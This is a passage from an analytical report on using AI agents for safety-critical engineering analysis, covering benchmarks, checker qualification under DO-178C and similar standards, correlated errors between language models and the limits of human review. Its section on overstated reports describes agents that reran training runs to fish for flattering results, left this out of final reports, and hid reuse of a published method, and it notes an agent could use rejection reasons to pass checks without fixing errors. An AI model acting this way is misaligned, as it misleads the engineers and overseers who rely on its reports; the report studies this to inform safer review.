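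Error rates can be much lower on a narrower task, even with older models. *Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline of agents, built on the open-weight models GPT-OSS 120B and Llama 3.3 70B, that turns a written description of a building frame into input files for three structural analysis programs. The researchers tested 20 frames ten times with each program. The pipeline produced error-free scripts in all 200 trials for SAP2000, 198 of 200 for ETABS and 195 of 200 for OpenSees.

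That is a failure rate of about 1.2 per cent, on a very uniform set of problems. Every description followed the same template, every frame had fixed supports and elastic members, and the load pattern never changed. Geng and colleagues attribute the few failures mainly to differences in the programs' syntax. The result suggests that a company can get high reliability from a modest model by narrowing its task, but it provides little evidence of how the model would handle a frame that doesn't fit the template.

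Loads seem to be a weak point when models work more freely. *VFEAgent* (2026) rates finite element scripts written by two general-purpose models, Qwen-3-Max and Grok-4, which newer models have since overtaken. Both scored 0.69 out of 1 for boundary conditions but only 0.37 for loads. In an analysis of failed scripts, the most common fault, at 45 per cent, was neglecting the steps that make a script run, such as describing the whole model correctly but never submitting the job. An engineer would notice at once that such a script had produced no result, whereas a wrong load produces a result that looks normal.

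For this reason, an experiment's definition of success matters as much as its score. *PDE-Agents* (2026) reports 1,339 successes in 1,369 simulation runs, or 97.8 per cent, most of them on the first attempt. The sample is large enough to make this figure statistically reliable, but success appears to mean only that the simulation finished. The failures the paper describes are mostly invalid combinations of boundary conditions, models too large for memory, and calculations that diverged. A run that converged but solved the wrong problem would presumably count as a success.

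Flow simulation has the same difficulty, perhaps to a worse degree, because few flows have a hand formula as convenient as the one for a beam. Some newer benchmarks for solvers of partial differential equations, the kind used in flow simulation, are stricter. Hamdi and colleagues describe PDEAgent-Bench, which requires code to run, reach a set numerical accuracy and finish within a time limit. These checks detect bad numerical work, but not a model of the wrong physics unless the task specifies the right physics. In a design office, choosing the physics is part of the engineer's job.

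### Design work and safety-critical code

Experiments on design tend to demonstrate a single case. Tan ran a structural analysis of a tapered, stiffened section of wing spar (the main beam of a wing), dividing the work into 17 units. A language model wrote the program that generates the part's geometry, and conventional programs did the computing. The geometry program passed all 23 automatic checks on the first attempt.

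The stresses also looked favourable, but Tan did not accept them as a pass. The rules fixed before the run required evidence that smaller elements would not change the answer much, and that evidence was insufficient, so an engineer had to judge the result. This shows that a careful procedure can stop a favourable result from being accepted without review. It provides almost no evidence about the model's error rate, since one success rules out only error rates above 95 per cent. Tan does not claim certification or structural safety. The redesigned stent described earlier is also a single success, chosen to show what a model can do.

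In *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, Umer (2025) reports a small experiment on safety-critical code, using models that are now well out of date. Umer gave five free chatbots the same prompt, requesting C++ code to calculate checksums, which reveal whether data has changed in transit. The code had to comply fully with MISRA C++, a set of coding rules for critical systems. A conventional analysis program then counted the violations.

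None of the five programs complied. Each contained between 13 and 67 violations in fewer than 70 lines of code, and the program with the fewest did not compile. The totals make the code look worse than it was, because one line can break several rules. Twelve of the 18 violations in ChatGPT's program came from a single line of test data. When Umer pointed out one of the other six, ChatGPT corrected it.

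A current agent can run the same analysis program and revise its code until the warnings stop, so these violations are no longer very informative. Umer's experiment also did not test whether the checksums were right. A program can follow every MISRA rule and still limit the actuator to 5,400 N instead of 3,600 N.

### One correct answer and consistent answers

Newer models make fewer mistakes per attempt but still have trouble being right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, grouped into families of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them.

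The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variants of the same question, their average fell to 85.8 per cent. Much of the fall comes from multiplying probabilities, since four independent tries at 97 per cent each would all succeed only 89 per cent of the time. A company that saw only the single-try figure might think the models nearly perfect at these questions.

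Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the models' remaining wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with perception than with text. Any agent that takes dimensions from a drawing or, like Wilke's agents, from a photograph therefore risks misreading them. It would be safer to take the dimensions from the computer model of the part, where they are stored as numbers.

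However, 85.8 per cent is not a sound estimate for office work. When Kelly and colleagues wrote the original questions, they kept only those that at least one of five models answered incorrectly in a few tries, so the set contains more difficult cases than a random sample of easy questions would. It also consists of single questions and answers, with no tools. An agent that can run programs may do better on some of these tasks, but it also has more steps where it can make a mistake.

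### Reports that overstate the result

In all these experiments, the researchers judged the work itself. An engineer who has to approve an agent's work mostly sees the agent's report, which may make the work sound better than it is.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked AI agents to invent a better method of training language models, comparable to one that human researchers had published in a recent paper the agents had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time. Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement, after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

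Both agents nevertheless reported inflated scores. They had repeated nearly identical training runs, and with enough reruns, chance variation would make even a useless method look good. Fable 5's notes described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both reports also overstated how original their methods were. They contained few directly false statements, but they omitted the information readers most needed.

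The agents in the experiment were doing machine-learning research and struggling with a hard goal. An agent analyzing a routine bracket has less reason to search for a flattering result, but it has the same opportunity, because the bracket appeared to pass with 10 mm elements and failed with smaller ones. An agent told to find a passing design could run all the models and report only the coarsest. Every number in that report would be genuine, so an engineer could discover the omission only from a complete log of the runs.

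Newer models did not fully solve the problem. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, but it did so by partly rebuilding the published method, which was probably in its training data, and its report did not mention this. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of an agent's research carefully, which cancels part of the saving. A company testing an agent should therefore score the agent's files and logs and ignore its summary of how well it did.

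### What no benchmark yet measures

Benchmark tasks differ from certified work in ways that mostly raise the agent's score. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, note that benchmarks often consist of tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train their models for the test. Epoch AI instead gave models some of its own office work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged them by the standards it applies to people. The best two, the recent models Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent. The tasks did not involve stress analysis, but like engineering design they required the model to find the relevant background and deal with messy information.

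The engineering benchmarks start from a complete and consistent description of the problem, but the load reports a stress office works from may be incomplete or inconsistent. When a report is unclear, the right response may be to stop and ask. A benchmark that scores only finished answers counts asking as a failure and rewards guessing.

The scores also give every mistake the same weight. A slightly misrounded stress and a margin with the wrong sign each count as one failure, although only the second endangers anybody. An office would want a separate figure for errors that make a failing part appear to pass. If a tenth of all errors are of this kind, an agent that errs in 1 per cent of calculations makes one dangerous error per 1,000 calculations, and confirming that rate takes ten times as many test cases as confirming the overall error rate.

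Error rates for engineers doing the same tasks would be just as useful. A tool's error rate of 1 per cent may be excellent or unacceptable, depending on how often engineers misread the same reports. Few companies are likely to know their engineers' rate, because they can count only the mistakes that somebody caught.

No benchmark yet measures how many wrong calculations would end up in a signed certification report. That number depends on the checks and the reviewers as well as the agent, so it can't be determined from a score for the agent alone. A company could measure it by planting known errors among the agent's calculations, sending them all through its normal review, and counting how many wrong margins someone signs.

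## Accepting the output by checking it instead of trusting the tool

A company that cannot show that its agent is reliable can leave it unqualified and accept each output only after a check that does not depend on the agent. The main standards allow this. DO-178C exempts a tool from qualification if someone verifies its output, NQA-1 lets engineers verify results case by case, and EASA's September 2026 paper takes a similar approach to AI tools. A good check works however the output was produced, just as a program that measures a bracket will reject one that is 1 mm too short whether a person or an agent drew it.

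### Four kinds of check

The simplest way to check an output is with a *checker*, a conventional program that accepts or rejects the output against a written criterion. If an agent writes the computer model of the bracket, a checker can measure the arm, the cross-section and the bolt holes and compare them with the specification. The checker must never accept a bad model, but it may sometimes reject a good one, since that wastes time but endangers nobody.

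A machine-checked proof covers every case. The actuator's software must never command more than 3,600 N, whatever its sensor readings, and tests can cover only some of the possible readings. A *model checker* is a program that can prove such a property for all of them. Model checkers are complicated and can have bugs, so some model checkers also produce a certificate, a record of the proof that a separate program can check. In a 2017 NASA report, Wagner, Cofer and colleagues investigated whether a project could qualify the certificate checker under DO-330 instead of the model checker. Wagner, Mebsout and colleagues showed in *Qualification of a Model Checker for Avionics Software Verification* that this was feasible for a model checker called Kind 2. The same approach would also suit an agent that writes proofs, because the proof checker rejects any step that does not follow.

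An alternate calculation computes the same quantity by a different method, such as a hand formula alongside a finite element model. The two rarely agree exactly, so engineers must decide how large a difference to tolerate. Suppose they accept 20 per cent because the real part is not quite the beam that the hand formula assumes. Leaving out the safety factor raises the permitted force by half, from 3,600 N to 5,400 N, so the comparison would reveal that error. But reading the 150 mm arm as 125 mm lowers the stress by only 17 per cent, which is within the tolerance, so engineers would not detect the error.

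Engineers can also check the agent's program instead of its results. They review and freeze a script that prepares the input for an established solver and calculates the margin. One careful review can then cover hundreds of results, provided the brackets stay within the range the engineers tested.

### What the standards ask of the checker

Under DO-178C, a project can verify an unqualified tool's output with a combination of reviews, analyses and other tools, but Pothon notes that together they must satisfy every objective that applies to that output. DO-330 includes guidance on using a qualified tool to check another tool's output, and projects typically do this with unqualified code generators.

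The checker then has to be qualified instead of the agent, but to a much less demanding level. For level A software, the checker needs TQL-5 or TQL-4 rather than the TQL-1 the agent would need. A short program that compares numbers can meet either level with ordinary effort.

A frozen script that writes the cap does not get this reduction. Its output goes into the product, so it needs TQL-1 for level A software unless someone verifies the output. But a script of a hundred readable lines can have the design records that a language model lacks.

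Other standards treat the agent and the checker differently:

| Standard | The agent, if a checker covers its output | The checker |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Needs no qualification | TQL-5 or TQL-4 for level A software |
| ISO 26262 | TCL1, if the project can justify high confidence in detection | Has impact TI2 and needs its own confidence level |
| IEC 61508 | Stays in its class, which is T3 for the force cap | T2 |
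| NQA-1 | Needs no advance approval | Needs preverification within stated limits, unless engineers verify its results too |

### The error left over

No check catches everything. The share of results that are wrong and still get through is

error left over = agent's error rate × share of wrong results that the check misses.

If the agent gets 2 per cent of results wrong and the check misses 5 per cent of those, one result in 1,000 contains an undetected error. A file of 200 force caps then has an 18 per cent chance of containing at least one wrong value.

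The miss rate depends on which mistakes the agent makes. Suppose a checker recalculates each margin with the safety factor but takes the load's status from the agent's summary:

| Agent's mistake | How often the agent makes it | Share the check misses | Error left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slip | 1.0% | 1% | 0.010% |
| Safety factor left out | 0.5% | 1% | 0.005% |
| Limit load read as ultimate | 0.5% | 100% | 0.500% |
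| Total | 2.0% | 26% | 0.515% |

Nearly all the remaining error comes from the one mistake that the agent passes on to the checker. If an office tested the checker only with arithmetic slips and missing factors, it would measure a miss rate of 1 per cent and expect 0.02 per cent of results to be wrong, but the true figure would be about 26 times higher.

More checks of the same kind would not help. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) explains that the errors that survive early checks are the ones the verifier is worst at spotting, and some of them it never spots. Let p be the share of the agent's results that are right, and b the share of its errors that the verifier never catches. Even after endless checking, the share of accepted results that are right cannot exceed

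p / (p + (1 − p) × b).

With p = 0.98 and b = 0.25, the limit is 99.5 per cent.

Letting the agent try again after each rejection raises the share of jobs that end with a wrong result. If the agent is wrong 20 per cent of the time and the check misses 5 per cent of its errors, 1 per cent of first attempts are wrong and accepted. If the agent keeps trying until the check accepts something, 1.2 per cent of jobs end with a wrong result. The figure could be higher still if the agent receives the reasons for each rejection and uses them to pass the check without fixing the problem.

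### A second language model as the check

A second language model can read a load report, which most conventional checkers cannot. Its value as a checker depends on how often it repeats the agent's mistakes. Suppose the agent and the second model each misread 10 load reports out of 100. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both misread about one report, so the second model would miss about 10 per cent of the agent's errors. If they misread seven of the same reports, it would miss 70 per cent.

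Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this kind of overlap. They started from an existing measure,

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

in which two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. For the two models above, chance alone would give an agreement of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they share seven mistakes, they agree on 94 of the 100 reports, so k = 0.12 / 0.18 = 0.67. The refined measure in the paper also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement, and uses the probability that each model gives to each answer.

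Goel and colleagues applied their measure to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. In another experiment, nine models judged other models' responses without seeing the correct answers. They gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models and found that they often make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. On another set, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did accurate models from different companies. A model used as a judge overrated models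 less accurate than itself, because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct.

These figures don't directly give a miss rate for load reports, and the models are now old. Newer evidence is mostly consistent with them. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17, so no vote among them could have solved those problems. Those 17 make up 5.2 per cent of the set, more than twice the rate that correlations between pairs of models would predict. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent.

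Models share fewer errors on some tasks than on others. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared three leading models that checked agents' work against written criteria, and their errors overlapped by only 16 to 21 per cent. Using models from different families does not guarantee a small overlap. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the two models with the most similar errors came from different families.

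In the most relevant experiment, reported in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts that a language model had written. Two reviews by the same model, each in a fresh session, found 42.7 per cent of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by a different model raised this to 56.7 per cent, which still left more than four errors in ten undetected. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest of the other models, so the gain may have come from a better reviewer rather than from mixing models.

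A second model is therefore useful for finding errors, but its approval is weak evidence that a result is right. An engineer should open the load report if the model objects to the bracket's margin, but its agreement tells the engineer little unless the office has measured how often it misses the kinds of error the agent makes. The second model should work from the original load report in a fresh session, without the agent's summary. Even then, as *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (2026) warns, repeated checks of one source share any error in that source. If the load report itself has a misprint, only another document, such as the loads department's data file, can reveal it.

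### When the criterion leaves out part of the requirement

A checker can work perfectly and still accept a dangerous bracket, because it enforces the formalized requirement, which may differ from the actual one. The table below compares three possible criteria for the bracket's margin in two cases. The agent reports a margin of +0.35 in both, in the first because it left out the factor and in the second because it misread the load.

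| The checker confirms that | Safety factor forgotten | Limit load recorded as ultimate |
|---|---|---|
| the margin follows from the agent's stress, allowable and factor | Accepts | Accepts |
| the factor is also 1.5 if the agent records a limit load | Rejects | Accepts |
| the factor is also 1.5 unless the loads department's file marks the load as ultimate | Rejects | Rejects |

The top criterion tests only the arithmetic, which is correct in both cases. The bottom one catches both mistakes, but it would still accept a margin based on the wrong arm length or the wrong alloy.

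Tan distinguishes the gap between the formalization and the checker's code from the gap between the requirement and the formalization. Engineers can sometimes close the first by proving the code correct. A proof generally can't close the second if the requirement is in ordinary language, since, as *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) points out, only the user knows what the words were meant to cover.

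Machine-checked proofs have the same weakness. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that must sort a list. If the formalization says only that the output must be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list can be proved to meet it. The paper's test set includes 182 deliberately mismatched pairs of requirement and formalization in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and the verifier accepts all 182 formalizations.

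Amster and colleagues also tested a partial remedy. One language model translates the formalization back into plain English without seeing the requirement, and another compares the two texts. For the top criterion in the table, the translation might read "the margin must agree with the stated stress, allowable and factor", and an engineer would notice that 1.5 is missing. The method caught 94.5 per cent of the mismatched pairs in Dafny and wrongly flagged about 8 per cent of the matching ones. In the mathematical language Lean, it caught 88.4 per cent of the mismatches. A colleague who has not read the requirement could do the same translation by hand, which would be worthwhile for a checker that will pass thousands of results.

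Tan gives a formula for whether a checked agent does better than the engineers it replaces. With a checker that correctly enforces its formalization, the change in the share of correct results is

share of outputs admitted × (engineers' error rate on those cases − share of admitted outputs that meet the formalization but not the requirement).

The formula assumes that rejected cases go to a process that does as well as the engineers would have done. Suppose the checker accepts 90 per cent of brackets, and engineers would have got 2 per cent of those wrong. If gaps in the formalization leave 0.5 per cent of the accepted brackets wrong, the overall share of correct results is 1.35 percentage points higher than if engineers had done all the work. If they leave 3 per cent wrong, the share is 0.9 points lower, even though the checker has no bugs.

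### Matching the check to the work

Tan's framework divides a job into small units and assigns each one a type:

| Type | Who or what does the work | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| A | AI produces the output, and a checker admits or rejects it | Every admitted output meets the formalization, if the checker is correct |
| B | AI produces the output, and a score calibrated on cases with known answers decides | At a stated confidence, the error rate among admitted outputs is below a limit and the share admitted is above a minimum |
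| C | An authorised person decides, with AI as adviser or as author of a draft | An authorised person released the output, which may still be wrong |
| D | An established conventional tool | The tool's output reaches the product without an AI substitute |
| E | People work without AI | No AI output contributed |

Tan does not rank these guarantees. Type A covers each output, but only within its formalization. Type B holds on average, for one version of the model and one recurring kind of case, so it is unavailable for a one-off design. Type C establishes who took responsibility but gives no error rate.

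The bracket job would use several types. A program that draws the bracket fits type A, because a checker can measure the result. Reading the load report would usually be type C, although an office with a steady supply of similar reports might calibrate a type B score for it. The margin belongs in type D, because a program has to calculate it to check it, which makes the agent's version unnecessary. Tan's general rule is that AI adds nothing that justifies its use where the check merely repeats the calculation.

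Before AI is used in a unit, the evidence required for that type of unit must be in place, such as tests of the checker or a record of who may approve a draft. Until then, the existing process continues. Someone must also confirm that the units cover the whole requirement. If reviewers look only at what is listed as left out by the checkers, nobody checks a part of the requirement that is missing from both the checkers' list and the reviewers' list.

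### The wing-spar study

The wing spar in Tan's study was 2.4 m long, with four holes and three stiffeners. Of the 17 units of work, one was type A, six were type D and ten were type C. In four of the type C units, a person accepted or rejected AI drafts, and in the other six the AI could only advise.

The type A unit was the program that draws the spar. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote it in about 40 seconds, without access to the checker or to a reference program. The checker ran the program, reloaded the resulting geometry and made 23 checks on features such as the hole positions, with a tolerance of 0.001 mm on lengths. If the model had failed three times, an engineer's program would have had to pass the same checks.

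The model's program passed the checker at the first attempt. The evidence for accepting it came from earlier tests, in which the checker rejected 15 deliberately faulty versions of the geometry. In one of these, a hole was in the wrong place even though the program printed the correct overall dimensions.

Conventional programs then calculated the stresses on three meshes, from 3,218 to 47,046 elements. To pass, the stress had to stay below the allowable and change by no more than 5 per cent between the medium and fine meshes. At the highest load, the flange stress was 246.5 MPa on the fine mesh, just over half of the 469 MPa allowable. But it was 182.6 MPa on the medium mesh, a difference of 26 per cent, and the stress in the stiffeners also changed too much. The evaluation program therefore did not pass any of the stress criteria and left the decision to an engineer. It passed the spar for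 buckling because the calculated buckling load was 4.8 times the reference load, above the required 1.5, and barely changed between meshes.

The flange result also exposed a gap in the formalization. Tan had expected an artificial stress peak at the clamped end and excluded that area from the rule, but a second peak appeared at the other end, where the load enters the spar, which the rule did not exclude. A later calculation that left out both ends changed by only 0.2 per cent, so the flange was probably sound. Tan left the verdict as it was, because changing the rule after seeing the result would have defeated its purpose.

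The study covers one case. The framework's own author led it throughout, approved the criteria and made the engineering judgements. Tan ran the solver once, measured no saving in time, and does not claim certification or that the whole workflow is dependable.

Tan's audit of an earlier run of the same analysis may be more useful to a company starting out. That run's records described some checks as formal or statistical verification, but the surviving evidence indicates that they were undocumented human judgement. None of the 22 items in the audit had all the evidence its type required.

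### What is cheap to check

Checking saves work only if it costs less than doing the job again. This varies widely:

| Agent's output | How to check it | Cost compared with doing the work |
|---|---|---|
| Computer model of a part | Measure it against the specification | Low |
| Formal proof | Run a proof checker | Low |
| Solution of a large set of equations | Put the answer back into the equations | Low |
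| Best design found after many trials | Simulate the final design once | Low, if only its adequacy matters |
| Values copied into a parameter file | Compare them with the approved source | Low |
| Margin for a simple bracket | Recalculate it | About the same |
| Status of a load in a report | Read the report again | About the same |
| Failure rates for 200 components | Look them all up again | About the same |
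| Seismic analysis of a piping system | Build a second model | About the same |
| List of the critical load cases, or a report of no faults | Search again for anything missing | About the same |

Even the easy checks have limits. Substituting an answer into the equations reveals a numerical error, but not that the agent clamped the bracket in the wrong place and so wrote the wrong equations.

Most of the judgement that an agent brings inside the tool, such as reading documents and deciding which cases matter, takes a lot of work to check, and a person will usually have to do it. If the agent has to quote its source for every load, an engineer can confirm a load's status in seconds. But an engineer who reads only the quoted line, "limit load: 4,000 N", will miss a note on the next page that changes the load to 4,400 N.

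## How far human review can be relied on

Conventional checkers can't read an unfamiliar load report, so nearly every current scheme leaves that job to a competent person. GKN's engineers worked this way, and Fraunhofer IESE's *Unlocking Automotive Safety* describes a similar arrangement for cars, where a language model drafts a hazard analysis and engineers review, modify or approve each entry. DO-178C's exemption for verified output and the nuclear rule on independent checks also push companies toward human review.

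### What counts as a check

If the agent has recorded the bracket's 4,000 N as an ultimate load, an engineer who reads its whole report will find that every line follows from the one before, down to the margin of +0.35. This check confirms only that the report is internally consistent.

To verify the margin independently, the engineer has to recalculate it from the load report, the drawing and the material data without consulting the agent's report.

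Some analyses are too large for a reviewer to redo. The reviewer of a large piping model can still test its assumptions by comparing the supports with the drawings, tracing the loads to their source, estimating the highest pipe stress by hand, and asking for another run with a doubtful assumption changed. These checks are weaker than a second model, but they cover the decisions an agent is most likely to get wrong.

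### What people do with wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem that the aid did not flag. Signing the +0.35 would be an error of commission, while failing to notice that the agent had left out a second load case would be an error of omission.

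Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experimental evidence in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found automation bias in both experts and beginners, and in both teams and individuals. Training and instructions did not prevent it. Complacency, a related problem, arises when several tasks compete for a person's attention, and simple practice does not eliminate it. Writing "review carefully" into a busy stress engineer's procedure is therefore unlikely to achieve much.

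A written explanation gives the reviewer something to test, so it might help. Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), with about 100 online workers in each group. The workers judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. They saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. The AI was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the logic questions. Workers earned bonuses for accuracy, and on the reviews they could not reach the top bonuses just by copying the AI.

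On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time, and seeing the AI's answer and confidence raised this to 89 per cent. Adding an explanation did not significantly improve accuracy further on any task. It made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, right or wrong. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, people did better with an explanation when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. The book reviews did not show this pattern, perhaps because the AI's mistakes there were easy to spot.

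The logic questions resemble a strength report more closely than the other tasks do. An expert wrote a short, plausible argument for every answer, including the wrong ones, and an agent can write one for "ultimate" in a strength report. Fraunhofer IESE reports that detailed reasoning increased engineers' confidence in their hazard analyses, but Bansal's experiment makes it hard to treat that confidence as evidence that the analyses were better.

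*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a more recent experiment on how people respond to AI advice. With one version of the interface, participants overrode 43.8 per cent of wrong advice and accepted 67.8 per cent of correct advice. With another, the figures were 35.4 and 77.4 per cent. The interface changed how often participants agreed with the AI, but did not make them better at telling correct advice from wrong.

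General suspicion is an expensive remedy, then. If an office reviewed 1,000 margins, 20 of them wrong, at these rates, the more suspicious reviewers would catch nine wrong margins and the others seven. To catch those two extra errors, they would also reject about 94 more sound margins. (The real rates for brackets would differ, not least because the participants received wrong advice far more often than 2 per cent of the time.)

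### Do engineers and programmers do better?

Online workers have little at stake, and there is evidence that this affects how much automation bias studies find. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine gave online workers unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies that gave experts a realistic task from their own work found much weaker evidence of bias, or none.

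This seems to conflict with Parasuraman and Manzey's finding about experts. Both could be right if experts check well when they have time and a reason to look, and badly when they are overloaded. A stress engineer reviewing one bracket is probably more reliable than the online experiments suggest, but may not be when reviewing fifty.

Expertise also protects less where the AI is weak. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities.

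Most of the recent evidence on professionals comes from programmers. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 people as they reviewed code that was either labelled as written by a language model or left unlabelled. The label made them spend more time on the code but didn't change how closely they scrutinised it. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, most of whom reported less initial trust in changes written by AI. They said they used much the same range of checks as for human work. So programmers don't seem to review code less carefully because AI wrote it, but neither result shows how many faults they find.

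*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers reviewed code with the help of reviews written by a language model. They found more minor issues but no additional severe ones, and they saved no time. The AI's comments had redirected their attention. A reviewer in a stress office who is given an AI-written list of concerns could likewise resolve ten remarks about rounding and never open the load report.

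None of these experiments had stress engineers checking an agent's strength calculations. The share of wrong margins that such engineers would miss remains unknown.

### NASA's look at assurance arguments

An *assurance argument* is a written case that a system is safe, linking each claim to its evidence. Several research groups have proposed using language models to write these arguments or to look for "defeaters", facts that would undermine them. NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman surveyed 14 works to see whether any science supported the idea, and found that only eight described any test of how well it worked. They presented the study in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025).

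The tests were weak. Four works quizzed models on matters such as notation, although the answers are in online manuals. Six compared a model's output with human-written examples. In one, a model looked for defeaters to 58 propositions in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, and its developers reported that it fully identified more than half. But the human-written examples were older than the models' training data, so a model might have reproduced them. They were also small and academic, with little of the material a real aircraft project needs. Graydon and Lehman found no evidence that the ability extends to full safety arguments in any field.

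They worry most about convincing text produced without regard for the truth, which is how they define bullshit, following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Their example is an AI summary from a Google search about safety cases for "PES", which in this field presumably means programmable electronic systems. In the summary, it stood for personal protective equipment. The summary gave tidy definitions of claim, evidence and argument, listed the steps for building a safety case, and ended with advice on masks and gloves.

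Any safety engineer would see that the masks are absurd. The wrong term in the bracket report, "ultimate load", is harder to spot because a correct report might also contain it.

Graydon and Lehman also object to the claim that automation must be an improvement because people make mistakes. Supervising a model is a different task from writing an assurance argument, and nobody knows how well people do it. They want experiments that test the complete system, including the supervisor, and compare it with cheaper aids such as a checklist of common defeaters.

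The complaint about supervisors still applies, although the Google example is dated because models have improved a great deal since May 2025. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but a reviewer who has just seen 200 correct margins in a row has less reason to expect a wrong one.

### When the work arrives faster than people can review it

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business software company for 28 months. The company had set out to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer using AI. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Total volume roughly tripled because the number of active developers also grew, but the pool of reviewers grew only by half, so each reviewer's load doubled.

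| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89 per cent | 68 per cent |
| A human review with a written comment | 39 per cent | 21 per cent |
| Human approval without comment | About 50 per cent | About 50 per cent |
| An automated AI review | 19 per cent | 84 per cent |

The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout. Nearly all the extra reviews were approvals without comment, which roughly doubled. Some of those reviewers may have read the code closely and found nothing to say, but it is impossible to tell from the records which ones did.

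Even so, the share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise. Reverts per developer increased, but more slowly than the number of changes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that many defects, incidents and maintenance problems do not lead to reverts.

A low revert rate is encouraging for ordinary business software, because customers use the product every day and notice much of what breaks, and the company can undo a change quickly. A stress office, however, could sign hundreds of wrong margins and still have a revert rate of zero, because normal service would not reveal the errors. Even at 4,000 N, roughly the highest load expected in service, the stress in the bracket is only 200 MPa, well below the 270 MPa allowable, so it would hold flight after flight. The missing safety factor would matter only on the rare occasion when the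 load was much higher or the metal weaker than expected.

The finding about reviewers applies better here. If an agent produces 300 calculations overnight and each takes 20 minutes to check properly, checking them all takes 100 hours. An engineer with one eight-hour day for the job has 96 seconds per calculation, which is only enough time to read a summary.

Human review is also declining in other software projects. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that did take place. People who took part were often steering an agent rather than judging the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. The human review rate stayed at about 80 per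 cent for changes with no sign of AI, but fell from about 50 per cent to below 30 among "fleet operators", the most heavily automated contributors. These projects have no certification authority to satisfy. A company with mandatory signatures would still collect every one, but the danger is that they would become weaker evidence of careful review.

Pradas-Gómez and colleagues warn that an agent can take over the mundane tasks and leave engineers with "an exhausting supervisory role". Engineers learn to recognize a suspicious load report partly by doing such tasks, so an office that gives all of those tasks to an agent may eventually run short of people who can review the agent's work.

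### Who is responsible

In the United States, a licensed engineer who seals a drawing or calculation must have been in *responsible charge* of the work, which state laws generally define as direct control and personal supervision. The rule matters most for buildings, bridges and other work offered to the public. Most states exempt engineers employed by manufacturers, so the company's own signatories usually approve the design of an aircraft bracket instead.

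The responsible-charge rule predates agents but fits them fairly well. An engineer who seals a finished report from an agent is in much the same position as one who stamps a stranger's drawings. To be in responsible charge, the engineer would have to decide the inputs, the method and the acceptance criteria, and understand the work well enough to reject any step.

In 2024, the ethics board of the US National Society of Professional Engineers considered the case of an engineer who had used AI tools to draft design documents and reviewed the drafts only superficially. The board did not treat the use of AI as unethical in itself, but it expected the engineer to check the designs properly and stay in responsible charge of them.

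An engineer who directs the agent closely enough to seal its work is in effect the author of that work, so any independent check still needs a second engineer. Using an agent therefore does not reduce the number of signatures a company needs.

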